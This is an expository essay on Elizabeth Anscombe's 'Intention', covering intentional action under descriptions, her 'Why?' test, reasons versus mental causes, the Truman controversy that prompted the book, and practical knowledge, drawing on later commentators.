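# Anscombe on intention: being on the way to acting, and whether agents fix their own intentions

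## What it means to ask who fixes an intention

People use the concept of intention when they ask what someone is going to do, whether she did something on purpose, or what her aim was in doing it. It is a central topic in the philosophy of action, which asks how the things people do differ from the things that merely happen to them. Much of the modern debate starts from Elizabeth Anscombe (1919–2001), a pupil and translator of Ludwig Wittgenstein who later held his Cambridge chair. She wrote *Intention* (1957) after opposing Oxford's honorary degree for Harry Truman, the president responsible for the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* recounts that she had concluded his defenders did not understand the nature of his actions.

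### Three uses of one word

The book begins with three ways of talking about intention. A man who says on Monday, "I am going to visit the zoo on Thursday", expresses an intention for the future. A woman works a pump to fill a tank, and filling the tank is the intention with which she pumps. We can also say that she is pumping intentionally, which describes what she is doing now and need not mention any further aim.

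Anscombe thought it implausible that "intention" is ambiguous between three senses. Jeff Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, compares it with "bank", which does have more than one sense, to show how the two words differ. Anscombe also pointed to what goes wrong when someone builds a theory on one use alone. A man doodling on an envelope is doodling intentionally, though his intention need not concern the future and he has no further aim. A theory based only on the zoo example would wrongly imply that intention always concerns the future, and one based only on the pump example would wrongly imply that people act intentionally only when they have a further aim. In a passage that Richard Holton quotes at length in his lecture notes, *Anscombe I*, Anscombe concludes that if we are tempted to speak of "different senses" of a word that plainly has one, we are "pretty much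 in the dark" about the concept.

At that stage this is less an argument than what Noam Melamed (2020), in *Anscombe and the Unity of Intention*, calls a "conviction". Some support comes later in the book. Someone is going upstairs, and a friend asks why. The climber may reply "I'm going to get my camera", "I'm fetching it", or "to fetch my camera", and it makes no difference which answer the friend gets. Yet the first expresses an intention for the future, the second describes an intentional action, and the third gives the intention with which the person is climbing the stairs. Holton, in *Anscombe II*, stresses that Anscombe claimed this equivalence only "to a certain extent". A doodler acts intentionally with no further intention, and a man may intend to go to the zoo without yet having done anything about it. This leaves the question of why the three occur together as often as they do.

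Philosophers have usually tried to explain intention by treating one use of the term as basic and deriving the others from it, but they disagree about which use is basic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), they are most deeply divided over whether intention is a mental state that explains intentional action.

### One action under many descriptions

A cook is chopping vegetables for a salad with a knife she has not rinsed properly, so each stroke adds a little washing-up liquid. The same hand movements make it true that she is chopping vegetables, that she is making lunch, and that she is getting soap in the salad. But she is chopping the vegetables intentionally and is not getting soap in the salad intentionally. If we asked her why she was putting soap in, she would say she had no idea she was.

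Philosophers say that what she does is *intentional under the description* "chopping vegetables" but not under the description "getting soap in the salad". So the question "Did she do it intentionally?" is incomplete until somebody says what "it" is.

The cook is doing one thing, which she knows under some descriptions and not under others. Her not knowing a description doesn't always mean that she is doing a second thing, as an example of Anscombe's shows. A man is sawing a plank that, unknown to him, belongs to Smith. He knows that he is sawing a plank but not that he is sawing Smith's plank, yet sawing Smith's plank is not an extra job. Likewise, if the cucumber belongs to the cook's flatmate, chopping the flatmate's cucumber is not a second task.

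An agent may be unaware of the description of their action that matters most to other people. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) gives the example of Oedipus, who with a single blow struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally. Ignorance does not always excuse an agent. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame, adds that in judging responsibility we also ask whether people *should* have known that a description was true of what they were doing. A cook who never rinses her knives bears some responsibility for soap in the food, even though she never meant to put it there.

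### Announcing a plan and predicting an outcome

A student says, "I am going to fail this exam." She may be estimating her chances or telling her friends that she plans to fail. The words and the tense are the same either way, so they cannot distinguish a prediction from an expression of intention. Anscombe looked instead at the justification, if any, that the speaker could give.

Speaks gives an example of each answer. Suppose a friend asks the student why, and she replies that she has failed every other exam in the course. This is evidence that she will fail, so her remark was a prediction. If she replies instead that she really wants to annoy her parents, she has given a reason for acting, something that makes failing attractive to her, rather than evidence about her marks. In that case, her remark was an expression of intention.

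Speaks also notes that a student who means to fail could answer, "Because I always do what I want", which looks like evidence. But it is evidence only for someone who assumes she intends to fail, so the contrast still holds. More seriously, the contrast depends on the idea of a reason for acting, which is so far unexplained. Anscombe left that explanation until she reached the question "Why?", her test for whether an action is intentional.

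Anscombe's use of "prediction" can confuse readers, because she stretched the word to cover orders and expressions of intention as well as estimates of the future. Later writers mostly keep it for estimates. The two remarks also fail in different ways. A forecast fails when events turn out otherwise, while an expression of intention may be false because the student is lying about her plans, or sincere but not carried out.

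They also differ in who can make them. Anyone with access to the student's marks can predict that she will fail, and may do it better than she can, but only she can express her intention. As Melamed observes, even a friend who has the same intention can only quote hers, guess at it or take it for granted.

### Being in the middle of doing something

"She is crossing the road" presents an action as under way, whereas "She has crossed the road" presents it as complete. Linguists call the first form *imperfective*, and a sentence in this form can be true even if the action is never completed. If a woman steps off the kerb and a car hits her at once, she was crossing the road, although she never crossed it.

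The form also applies to interrupted actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* treats a man's buttering of toast as a single buttering even if he wanders off, forgets about it and takes it up again some minutes later in another room. A woman who is writing a letter is still writing it, in a broad sense, while she takes a break to cook a snack. English even allows the form before any visible start. Someone can naturally say today, "Kieran is visiting the zoo next Thursday," when Kieran has not even looked up the opening hours.

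Some philosophers hold that to intend to do something is already to be on the way to doing it, that is, in progress towards completing an intentional action, perhaps with no visible step yet taken. On the rival mental-state view, an intention is a state of mind that causes or guides action and can exist without it, so on Monday the man who intends to visit the zoo may have made up his mind and begun nothing. Michael Thompson developed the first of these views in *Life and Action* but, as the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Essays on Anscombe's Intention* points out, he did not argue there that it was Anscombe's. Richard Moran and Martin Stone have since interpreted Anscombe as holding it.

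### The agent's word and the onlooker's

To "fix" an intention can mean to find out what it is, as a surveyor fixes the position of a hill, or to decide what it will be, as a couple fix the date of their wedding. Until the couple decide, there is no date to find. People who ask who fixes an intention often shift between these senses, and so confuse several quite different claims about the agent.

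The *declaration claim* is that an agent settles what she intends by saying so, aloud or inwardly. As with the wedding date, saying it is supposed to make it so. Promises do work this way, since a person who says "I promise" in the right circumstances has thereby promised. The logician Peter Geach, Anscombe's husband, denied that intentions do, writing that "to say 'I intend' never constitutes an intention" (quoted by Melamed). But the claim has had adherents. Anscombe complained of Catholics who thought that a bomber could make the deaths of civilians accidental by an inner "direction of intention", an idea she found absurd.

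The *authority claim* is that an agent's word on her intention carries a weight that no one else's has. By itself, this claim is about how we find out what she intends. A witness who was alone in a room is in a special position to say what happened there, but her saying so doesn't make it true. Anscombe discusses why people go further and suppose a man to be the *sole* authority on his own intentions. He can form an intention and then do nothing about it, because something prevents him or he changes his mind, and the intention may still have been complete. If no one else saw any trace of it, it is natural to think that only he could tell us. The authority claim is weaker than this, since someone who accepts it can still hold that other evidence could outweigh the agent's word.

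The *perspective claim* is that what an agent intends depends on how she understands what she is doing. For example, the cook with the unrinsed knife does not intend to put soap in the salad, because she does not see herself as doing so. The claim is not about announcements or whom to believe.

In a second version of the story, the cook knows about the soap. One of her guests insulted her last week, and she has left the knife as it was to spoil his lunch. As she carries the bowl in, she tells everyone, and repeats to herself, that she only wanted to give them something nice to eat. A person can accept the perspective claim about this cook and reject the declaration claim. Her intention depended on how she understood what she was doing, and she understood it as spoiling the man's lunch. What she told everyone and herself did not change that intention.

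The authority claim remains open even then. Suppose the cook confesses the next day. One might think her confession outweighs anything the guests could have worked out from the taste of the cucumber. Or one might think she has told herself so many stories over the years that her sister is the better judge of what she was thinking. Someone who prefers the sister's word can still hold that the cook's own understanding is what both sisters are trying to get right.

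The sister raises the further possibility that a *third-party description*, an account of the action from someone other than the agent, could settle the matter. Often it seems to. Anscombe remarks that if she is sitting in a chair writing, any grown person from the same world would know it as soon as they saw her. Speaks adds that most descriptions of this kind also give the person's intention, so someone who sees a man reading can usually say that he intends to be reading. Guests who glance through the kitchen door can see, without asking, that the cook is making a salad.

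Melamed accepts that observers can report what people are doing in this way, but denies that such a report settles what the agent intends. The report implicitly ascribes an intention, and that ascription may be wrong even when the description fits what is happening. A guest who notices the suds and says "She's putting soap in the salad" speaks the truth in both versions of the story, but in the innocent version would be wrong to add that she is doing it on purpose. For Melamed, the ultimate test has to be the agent's own expression of her intention. A report based on observing herself as she might observe a stranger can't be that test, because it raises the same question again.

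Speaks instead questions how much the ease of observing intentions could show. Anscombe wrote that what a man actually does, which many would consider last in an inquiry into intention, was the first thing she considered. If her reason was that we learn people's intentions by watching them, the argument is weak, because physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, yet electrons do not consist of blips. Speaks prefers to read her as claiming that nobody can say what an intention for the future is without first giving an account of intentional action. The warning about electrons also applies to the agent's knowledge of her own intentions. The cook knows better than her guests what she intends, but without more argument, this would not show that her knowing it or saying it makes it so.

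## The question "Why?" and the mark of intentional action, 1957

On 1 May 1956 Oxford University's academics met to consider whether to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. Anscombe, then a tutor at Somerville College, argued that he was guilty of mass murder for the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that honouring him was no different in principle from honouring Nero or Genghis Khan. She persuaded very few people. She recalled in a pamphlet that someone had told the dons of St John's College that "the women" were up to something and that they had to go and vote them down. Truman received his degree that June. When a journalist asked him about her protest, he said he would make the same decision again.

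Anscombe was not a pacifist. She accused Truman of murder, which she took to be the intentional killing of the innocent, and she spent much of her speech on who counts as innocent in a war. She thought it too plain to argue that Truman had killed intentionally. The censor of St Catherine's, speaking for the proposal, protested that nobody can hold a man responsible just because "his signature is at the foot of the order". Anscombe remarked that such a speech did not deserve scrutiny.

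Within a year Anscombe had to take the point seriously. In February 1957 she gave a radio talk mocking Oxford's moral philosophers, and angry letters appeared in *The Listener*, the BBC's magazine, over the next seven weeks. In one, the philosopher Patrick Nowell-Smith asked whether Truman's act was signing an order, killing a number of Japanese, or saving a number of lives. If it was only the signing, Anscombe had no more right to condemn it than Truman's supporters had to defend it. If it included the killing because he foresaw it, it seemed also to include saving lives, which he expected too.

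Anscombe denied that Truman had saved lives because, by her account, he knew that Japan was trying to surrender on terms. But she granted the "colossal difficulty" of determining the character of an act, and gave the example of someone who, by posting a box of chocolates, poisons an aunt and secures an inheritance. She also told the magazine's readers that she was lecturing on such problems at Oxford, and those lectures became *Intention*.

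Rachael Wiseman, in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, reads *Intention* as Anscombe's answer to Nowell-Smith. On this reading, Anscombe was not building a theory of action but describing a distinction people already draw when they ask "What is she doing?" and would not accept just any true description of the person's movements as an answer. An ethics that forbids some kinds of action outright depends on this distinction, because nobody can apply "Do not murder" without a way of telling what kind of act someone has performed. The timing supports Wiseman, as does "Modern Moral Philosophy", published in January 1958, where Anscombe asks for an account of what a human action is, and of how intention affects its description, before moral philosophy goes any further.

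Most philosophers have read the book as the first sketch of a theory. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the founding document of contemporary philosophy of action. Wiseman says later writers took three theses from it and tried to complete or refute them: that intentional action is more basic than the mental state of intending, that agents know their own actions without observation, and that a person who does one thing by doing another performs a single action. An early reviewer, P. L. Heath, thought the book was hardly more than a first draft.

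The text supports Wiseman less than the dates do. Anscombe keeps ethics almost entirely out of it, and Elijah Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, quotes her remark that she is "very glad not to be writing either ethics or literary criticism". One small revision points the other way. Constantine Sandis (2016), in *Anscombe's Intentions*, compared the editions and found that Anscombe at first undertook to "justify" her account of intentional action, but in 1963 only to "clarify" it. Whatever its purpose, the account contains a test, and we can ask whether the test picks out the right actions.

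### Three ways of asking "Why?"

Anscombe proposes that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks separates that sense from two others. One is a request for evidence, which a student who predicts that she will fail her exam can answer by citing her earlier failures. Another is a request for a cause, as when you ask why the lights went out and a friend answers, "We blew a fuse." Anscombe's sense is a request for a person's reason for acting, as when you ask why a man suddenly left a lecture and are told that he needed more coffee.

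Anscombe could not define her question "Why?" as the one that asks for a reason for acting, because "reason for acting" was among the ideas she was trying to explain. She also could not define it as a question about something a person did. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a question about something done, but being startled was not a reason for knocking the cup over. To avoid the circularity, she collected the answers by which people reject the question, and then looked at what remained.

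### Answers that reject the question

The simplest way to reject the question "Why?" is to say "I did not know I was doing that." A man is sawing a plank, and a neighbour asks him why he is making that squeaky noise. If he had not noticed the noise, he rejects the question. He would not reject it if the neighbour asked why he was sawing. So the question, like the word "intentional", applies to an action only under some of its descriptions.

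People also reject the question "Why?" by saying that a movement was involuntary. Anscombe accepted this but could not build on it, because someone who can already tell the voluntary from the involuntary hardly needs her test. To mark off involuntary movements without using the word, she introduced non-observational knowledge, which does not rest on watching or on inference from evidence. For example, people can usually say whether their knee is bent without looking at it or going by a tingle in it. At this point Anscombe needed only the fact that people have such knowledge, not an explanation of how they can have it.

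With this notion, Anscombe could exclude several kinds of movement. We learn about the movements of our own gut by observation, if at all, so they are not intentional. Speaks adds the case of a woman in physical therapy who sees in a mirror that a machine is moving her arm in circles. She cannot say "I did not know," because she does, but it would be silly to ask her why she is doing it. Speaks concludes that the question "Why?" does not apply whenever a person lacks non-observational knowledge of the movement, even if she knows of it in some other way.

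Another of Anscombe's examples is the jerk that sometimes runs through the body as one falls asleep. The sleeper knows without observation that his body jerked, but he does not know in that way what caused it. Anscombe used this difference to classify the jerk as an involuntary movement.

### Causes that people know without observing them

A man leaps backwards when a crocodile barks and lunges at him. He knows about the crocodile by seeing and hearing it, but he knows without observation that it made him jump. Anscombe called this kind of cause a *mental cause*. The example shows that a person can know without observation both what his body did and what caused it, and still not have acted intentionally.

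Mental causes can produce feelings as well as movements. In an example that Holton recounts, a child becomes afraid of some red stuff on the stairs because she misheard a remark by her nurse. The remark caused her fear, but she is afraid of the red stuff, and would point at the stairs if someone asked her what was so frightening.

Similarly, what sets off an action may differ from the reason for it. Speaks imagines someone on the way to work who has a sudden mental image of a book, realises that he has left it at home, and turns round. The image made him turn, but his reason for turning was to get the book. A person can also have a reason without a mental cause. Someone who wants apples may get up and fetch some without the desire ever becoming a conscious event.

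Readers often credit Anscombe with the view that reasons are never causes, which Donald Davidson attacked in 1963. Speaks objects that in these passages she makes only the much weaker claim that some reasons are not *mental* causes. He is right about these passages, but she went further in the next section, which she summarized in her table of contents as "A motive is not a cause at all."

Anscombe did not think the line between reason and cause was always sharp. A man who says "I put it down because he told me to" may have dropped a vase at a sudden shout, or he may have heard an instruction and thought it best to obey. In cases between these two, it would be pointless to insist on "reason" or "cause".

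### Revenge, friendship and fetching a camera

To explain what a reason is, Anscombe distinguished three kinds of motive. A forward-looking motive is an aim, as when someone goes upstairs to fetch a camera. A backward-looking motive is something that has already happened, as when a man says, "I killed him because he killed my brother." An *interpretative* motive puts the action in a certain light, as in "He did it out of friendship."

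Backward-looking motives are hard to tell apart from mental causes, because both come before the action and explain it, as the brother's death does the killing and the crocodile's bark does the jump. Anscombe distinguished them by the role of ideas of good and harm. A man takes revenge only if he regards his brother's death as a harm and means to do harm in return. If he learned that his brother was alive, or came to think that death would be a blessing to his enemy, he would no longer have that reason to kill. The man who jumped away from the crocodile needed no such thoughts, and would have jumped whether or not he thought that jumping would do any good.

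In the first version of the test, the question "Why?" has the right sense when the agent answers by mentioning something future, interpreting the action, or mentioning something past that matters to the agent as good or bad, rather than by giving evidence or a mere cause.

The test also gives Anscombe a reply to Nowell-Smith, who had offered her a choice between counting only what Truman did at his desk and counting everything he foresaw. If we ask why he signed the paper, the answer is that he was ordering the bombing. If we ask why he was having the people of two cities killed, the answer, as Wiseman notes, is that their deaths were the means to Japan's surrender. He therefore killed them intentionally, as a means to his end, and did not merely foresee their deaths. Wearing down the nib of his pen was not intentional, even if he foresaw that too. Saving lives may have been intentional,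 if it was one of his aims, but this would not have justified the killing to Anscombe, who held that murder is excluded whatever else the murderer achieves by it.

### Acting for no particular reason

People often do things intentionally and have little to say about why. A woman who is asked why she is drumming her fingers on the table may answer, "No particular reason." If having a reason were the mark of an intentional action, her drumming would not be intentional.

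Anscombe's mark of intentional action is instead that the question "Why?" applies. She compared the woman's answer with saying "None" when asked how much money is in one's pocket. A person who says "None" has answered the question, whereas someone whose clothes had no pockets might reject it. In the same way, the drummer accepts the question and reports that there is no reason. "I don't know why I did it" can also count as an answer. Anscombe thus separated acting intentionally from acting for a reason, and claimed only that we can sensibly ask a person who acts intentionally for a reason.

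She added that "No particular reason" does not always make sense. If a neighbour spent the night carrying all her furniture onto the lawn and gave that answer in the morning, we could not understand her, even though her words were good English.

Lilian O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, thinks that Anscombe's comparison with money in a pocket fails. Some replies answer a question directly, while others correct a mistake in it. "Why did you steal the tarts?" presupposes that you stole them, and "I didn't steal the tarts!" corrects the mistake. "How much money do you have?" presupposes no particular sum, and the sum can be zero, so "None" is a direct answer. But a person who asks "Why are you raising your hand?" wants to know what recommended the action to the agent, and "No reason" means that nothing did. O'Brien concludes that this reply corrects the question, much as the denial about the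 tarts does, and that there are intentional actions to which the question does not apply.

One could defend Anscombe by pointing out that the drummer denies that she has a reason, whereas the man with the squeaky saw denies that he knew what he was doing, and that this difference still separates the intentional from the unintentional. O'Brien anticipates this defence and argues that if the drummer's reply matters because it draws on her special knowledge of her own action, then that knowledge is the mark of intentional action, and the practice of asking for reasons becomes a "theoretical third wheel".

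O'Brien also considers a fallback view, which explains intentional action through its typical cases, those done for reasons. John Schwenkler, who wrote a guide to *Intention*, compares an action with a competitive game, where it makes sense to ask who won. Perhaps an action done for no reason is like a game without a score, a defective case that we understand through the normal ones. O'Brien replies that drumming one's fingers takes know-how and control, and that the drummer knows what she is doing, so it is hard to see what is defective about it as an action. Adults usually act for reasons because they weigh things up, but O'Brien denies that this fact about adults tells us what an intentional action is.

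This criticism casts doubt on Anscombe's claim that the question "Why?" alone explains why some actions count as intentional and others don't, though it does not show that her test sorts them wrongly.

### If nobody ever had a reason

A little later in the book, Anscombe gave an argument that bears on O'Brien's point. She asked whether "No particular reason" could be the only answer anyone ever gave. In such a world people would never do one thing in order to do another, or say what they were going to do. Could they still act intentionally?

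Anscombe rejected the idea that "intentional" describes a style of moving, as "sad" describes a look on someone's face, because the same action can be intentional under one description and not under another. A man who saws a plank intentionally may make a noise unintentionally with the same movements, but a sad face doesn't stop being sad when it is described differently.

Her main argument concerns gasps, which a person knows without observation that she has made. In our world we can tell a gasp from an intentional action by asking why, since people regularly give reasons for intentional actions but not for gasps. In the imagined world, they would reply "I just am" every time. Their answers would not distinguish what they did on purpose from what they did involuntarily, and Anscombe concluded that there would be no such question as our "Why?" and no such thing as intentional action. Aristotle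 had tried to prove that all of a person's actions aim at one final end. Anscombe thought his proof was bad, but believed she had rescued the weaker claim that if there are intentional actions at all, some of them must belong to chains of reasons, in which people do one thing for the sake of another.

Speaks is not convinced. Anscombe admits that a person can do something intentionally for no reason, and Speaks asks why there could not be a world in which the only intentional actions are of this kind. Its inhabitants might lack the *concept* of intentional action, but it wouldn't follow that they lacked intentional actions. O'Brien makes the related point that even if we learn the concept by asking for and giving reasons, some actions that fall under it may be done for no reason.

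A banknote that nobody ever spends is still money, but only because people have spent and accepted other notes. Anscombe seems to have thought of idle actions in the same way, as depending on a practice to which they contribute nothing. The comparison helps her only if being intentional depends on a practice, as being money does. Speaks thinks that being intentional is a fact about the agent, which would hold whether or not anybody was there to ask "Why?" Neither of Anscombe's arguments shows that he is wrong.

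### The argument that nothing is added

In section 19 of the book, Anscombe argues that intentional actions, whether idle or purposeful, share no extra feature that gasps and jerks lack. The obvious candidate for such a feature is an intention, understood as a state of mind that accompanies the movement. Her argument is very compressed, and commentators reconstruct it differently, but it runs roughly as follows.

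1. Suppose that an action is intentional because of some feature present at the time of acting. Anscombe calls this feature *I*.
2. Without *I*, all that remains is something not yet intentional, such as the contraction of certain muscles when a man takes hold of a hammer. Anscombe's word for this is "preintentional".
3. Actions are intentional only under descriptions, so *I* has to settle which description applies. It has to make the man's movement intentional as "grasping the hammer", for example.
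4. What makes the movement a grasping of the hammer includes circumstances outside the man, such as where the hammer is. If we consider only the man at that moment, nothing connects *I* with those circumstances.
5. It would therefore be a happy accident if the *I* that occurred ever suited what he was doing.
6. Since people's intentions regularly suit what they are doing, no such feature can be what makes their actions intentional.

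Millgram points out that the results would be strange if the match were an accident. A cook's chopping could be intentional as part of her journey to work, or as enlisting in the army, if that happened to be the *I* that accompanied it.

Anscombe considered the possibility that the man has the right *I* because he knows his situation and guesses that his muscular contractions will result in his grasping the hammer. But she objected that people hardly ever know which muscles they are contracting. And if he summoned up the right *I* on purpose, the summoning would itself be an intentional action and would need its own *I*.

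Sandis reports that in the first edition the man guesses what the movement of his hand will result in, and that Anscombe changed the example to muscular contractions in 1958. She may have noticed that, on her own account, moving his hand and grasping the hammer could be one action under two descriptions, which would make it misleading to call one the result of the other. Muscular contractions are a better example of something that isn't yet an action.

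### A state of mind that guides the action

The argument's weak point is the step from "considered by himself at that moment" to "accident". Speaks grants that the argument may work against features of the agent taken alone, such as the physical condition of his body. But suppose that a hand movement is an intentional wave because an intention to greet someone caused it in the right way. Then it is no accident that the intention fits the waving, since the intention caused it.

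Millgram makes the same objection. Philosophers who regard intentions as mental states, most prominently Michael Bratman, think an intention directs an action, and a state that directs an action has to track what the person has done so far and her surroundings. It is no coincidence, for example, that a driver with a route in her head turns left where there is a road to the left. Millgram thinks the argument, taken on its own, probably should not have persuaded anyone.

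Candace Vogler's article *Nothing Added* (2016) is about this part of the book. In a later version, which Millgram quotes, she raises a different objection, that the idea of adding *I* to an action leaves out the order among the descriptions under which the action is intentional. A cook is chopping vegetables in order to make a salad, and making a salad in order to give her guests lunch. Each answer to "Why?" supplies a wider description of what she is already doing. Anscombe's example of a man at a pump has a longer series of such descriptions. An account of what makes the cook's action intentional has to explain how these descriptions are connected, and an ingredient that merely accompanies the chopping doesn't explain that.

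Millgram sees that the defender of mental states has a reply to this. The cook may have a plan in mind that represents the chopping as a step towards the salad and the salad as a step towards lunch. The order would then be part of the content of her mental state.

Millgram's own reply uses Aristotle's notion of a *formal cause*, the arrangement that makes some material into the thing it is. The formal cause of a bronze statue is its shape, and it makes no sense to suppose that the shape is in one room and the bronze in another. Millgram suggests that an intention is likewise the arrangement of an action's steps, in which the cook's chopping is for the sake of the salad. A mental state might keep her steps in that arrangement, but the arrangement alone determines under which descriptions she is acting intentionally.

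This position is more attractive than the one section 19 defends by itself, and it concedes a good deal. It allows that a state of mind may guide every intentional action, and denies only that the action's being intentional consists in such a state. Someone who wants to know how the cook gets lunch made will still be interested in that state of mind. The reply works best when an action is under way and has steps to arrange. Its implications for a cook who has only decided to make lunch tomorrow are less clear.

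### Falling over from dizziness

If nothing is added to a movement to make it intentional, the question "Why?" must be enough to distinguish intentional movements from others, and Speaks describes a case where it seems to fail. A woman is dizzy and falls over. She knows without looking that she is falling, because she can feel it. She also knows without observation that she is falling because she is dizzy. According to Speaks, she may even feel the dizziness causing the fall, yet she does not fall intentionally.

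Speaks summarizes the discussion of involuntary movements as the claim that people act intentionally when they know without observation both what they are doing and what is causing it. The case of the dizzy woman refutes this version of the test, because she meets both conditions but does not act intentionally.

But the man who jumps away from the crocodile meets the same two conditions, and cases like his led Anscombe to distinguish mental causes from reasons. In the summary that Holton reproduces from section 16, she states that being subject to mental causality is not enough to mark an action as intentional, and that the question lacks the required sense if its answer states a cause. "Because I'm dizzy" states a cause. It doesn't give anything the woman hopes to bring about by falling, interpret the fall as an act of friendship or anything else, or mention a past good or harm to which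 she is responding. The full test therefore correctly classifies her fall as not intentional. If she had let herself drop to get out of a dance, the question would have applied.

It gives that verdict by relying on the difference between reasons and causes, so a harder case is one in which the person can offer neither. The woman drumming her fingers says that there is no reason. A man who has just jerked awake might say, "No reason, it just happened." Both know without observation that they moved, and neither can point to a cause. Anscombe has to say that the woman answered the question and the man rejected it, even though their words are nearly the same. That seems right, but it depends on the woman knowing of her drumming as something she is doing, and the man knowing of his jerk only as something that happened to him.

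## Knowing what one is doing without observing it, 1957 and later readings

The woman drumming her fingers knows of the drumming as something she is doing. Anscombe's first examples of non-observational knowledge, such as knowing that one's knee is bent, fit her case fairly well, since her fingers are part of her body. In section 28 of *Intention*, Anscombe turns to a harder case, in which a woman is intentionally painting a wall yellow. If someone calls through the door to ask what she is doing, she can answer at once, without checking. But her answer is true only if yellow paint is going onto the wall, and it seems she would have to look to find that out, as anyone else would.

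In the next section Anscombe raises the same difficulty with the example of opening a window. To open a window is to make certain movements with a certain result, so someone who knows she is opening it knows that this is taking place. A neighbour across the street can know the same thing by watching. Anscombe asks how there can be two different knowledges of exactly the same thing.

People can know the same fact by remembering it, seeing it or hearing of it from a friend, and Moran (2004), in *Anscombe on ‘Practical Knowledge’*, points out that Anscombe had already allowed two ways of knowing where one's limbs are. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, explains why the window is a harder case. A friend's report depends on somebody having seen the thing, but Anscombe claims that the woman's knowledge depends on nobody's observation, neither her own nor the neighbour's.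 The window is also outside her body, unlike her knee, so it is hard to see how she could learn about it except through her senses.

### "I do what happens"

The *two-factor account* divides the action in two. On this account, the woman knows without looking that she intends to paint the wall yellow, and perhaps that her arm is moving up and down, but she learns by sight that the wall is changing colour. Li (2026), in *The Role of Observation in Practical Knowledge*, credits the account's name to Kevin Falvey.

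Anscombe called it "a mad account". The only sense she could give to "willing" was that of staring at an object and willing it to move. Painting would be like that if the woman strictly does nothing but will something, and the yellow wall is a result she hopes for. It would then be "just a grace of fate" if what happened ever coincided with what the woman did.

This retreat also has no natural stopping point. A woman under a local anaesthetic may think that she is moving her toe when it is lying still. Anyone who gives up the wall as too uncertain should therefore give up the toe as well, and say that she is "moving her toe" only in some inner sense. Anscombe considered this move and called it a "false avenue of escape".

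Her alternative was the slogan "I do what happens". The slogan, which allows that people sometimes fail, means that when the woman does open the window, her opening it and the window's getting opened are one event, and this event is what the woman knows about. Özaltun explains that if they were two events, something would have to bring them together each time, and that thing, rather than the woman, would be responsible for the open window.

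The two-factor account also assumes that people know their own movements better than the results, when often the reverse is true. Someone signing a cheque knows what she is writing but could hardly describe what her fingers are doing. Anscombe remarked that the only description she clearly knew of her own action might be of something at a distance from her.

Anscombe accepted that a person needs some knowledge of the world to paint a wall. The woman had to read the label on the tin. Once she knows, or correctly believes, that brushing from this tin will turn the wall yellow, she can turn it yellow intentionally, and according to Anscombe she then knows that she is doing so without learning it from watching. Her eyes help her paint, as they help people write. People who write with their eyes shut may run off the edge of the page, but they can still write and know what they are writing.

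### The shopper's list and the detective's

In section 32 Anscombe explains what kind of knowledge this could be by comparing two lists. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man's list reads "bread, butter, tea" but he comes home with bread, margarine and tea. The detective, who was standing too far away, has written the same words as the shopper, so neither list matches what was bought. The detective should change "butter" to "margarine" on his list, whereas the shopper should go back to the shop. Anscombe remarks that if the man's wife pointed out the margarine, he would hardly reply that there had been a mistake and alter his list.

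The shopping list expresses the man's intention if he wrote it and is an order if his wife did. In both cases, a simple disagreement between the list and what he buys is a mistake in what he did. The disagreement is not simple, and he has made no mistake of this kind, if the shop had run out of butter or he decided that margarine would do.

The detective's knowledge is *speculative*, meaning that it has to match facts that exist independently of it. *Practical knowledge*, an agent's knowledge of what she is intentionally doing, is like the shopping list in that it sets a standard for the action to meet. Anscombe complained that modern philosophers had an "incorrigibly contemplative conception of knowledge" and had lost sight of the practical kind.

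Anscombe took her account of the shopper's error from Theophrastus, Aristotle's pupil, who distinguished mistakes in performance from mistakes in judgment. If a man says to himself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B, we say that he pressed the wrong button, not that he described his action badly. In Campbell's *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge* (2018), a woman thinks she is drinking her own coffee until a colleague tells her that the cup is his. She puts it down and picks up her own, rather than simply revising her opinion about whose coffee it is and carrying on drinking.

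The lists are a weak illustration because a shopping list comes before the shopping. As Moran observes, it fits knowledge of what one is going to do better than knowledge of what one is doing now, and the puzzle was about the latter. Schwenkler, in *Understanding “Practical Knowledge”* (2015), responds by considering the shopper at the display case, holding a packet that he takes to be butter. If he finds that it is margarine, and still wants butter, he will put it back and look again. Suppose that another customer picks up a packet just to see what it is, and also takes it for butter. When she finds that she was wrong, she changes her mind and does nothing else. Both had the same belief about what they were holding, but only the shopper was using it to guide what he did.

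Anscombe thought that an agent's statement about her own action, unlike an order, can be false. Even if the agent neither lies nor misjudges anything, she can make her statement false by failing to do what she said. Özaltun imagines someone who says that she will visit a friend but gets lost and never arrives. What she said was false, but the next day people tell her that she should have printed a map, rather than calling her a liar or asking why she said it.

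### The cause of what it understands

In section 48 Anscombe writes that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", whereas speculative knowledge "is derived from the objects known". She was quoting Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian. She did not always say when she was drawing on him. Her daughter Mary Geach, whom Schwenkler cites, recalled her saying that people became prejudiced when they heard that a thought came from Aquinas.

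Aquinas wanted to explain how God knows the world, given that nothing can affect God. He answered that God knows things as their maker, and he illustrated this by contrasting two ways of knowing a house. The architect has the house in mind before it exists, and we judge the house by that idea, whereas visitors learn about the house from the house itself, and we judge what they say by it.

Schwenkler and several other commentators take Anscombe's phrase to mean a formal cause, like the shape of Millgram's bronze statue, or the order that makes letter tiles spell "stop" rather than "post". The phrase would be odd as a claim about an *efficient cause*, the Aristotelian term for what sets things moving, since knowing that one is painting a wall does not move the brush. Thomas Hobbes thought of the imagination as something like an efficient cause, the first internal beginning of every voluntary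 motion.

Schwenkler explains the idea with a cook called Vashti. She is moving her hand downwards, cracking an egg, making a soufflé and getting her daughter's breakfast, and each of these is her reason for the one before. Another woman could make exactly the same movement on the way to making an omelette or lunch. Vashti's understanding of what she is doing determines what she is making when the egg cracks, and nothing in the hand or the bowl does. Without that understanding, a hand might still come down and an egg might still break, but she would not be breaking it in order to make a soufflé.

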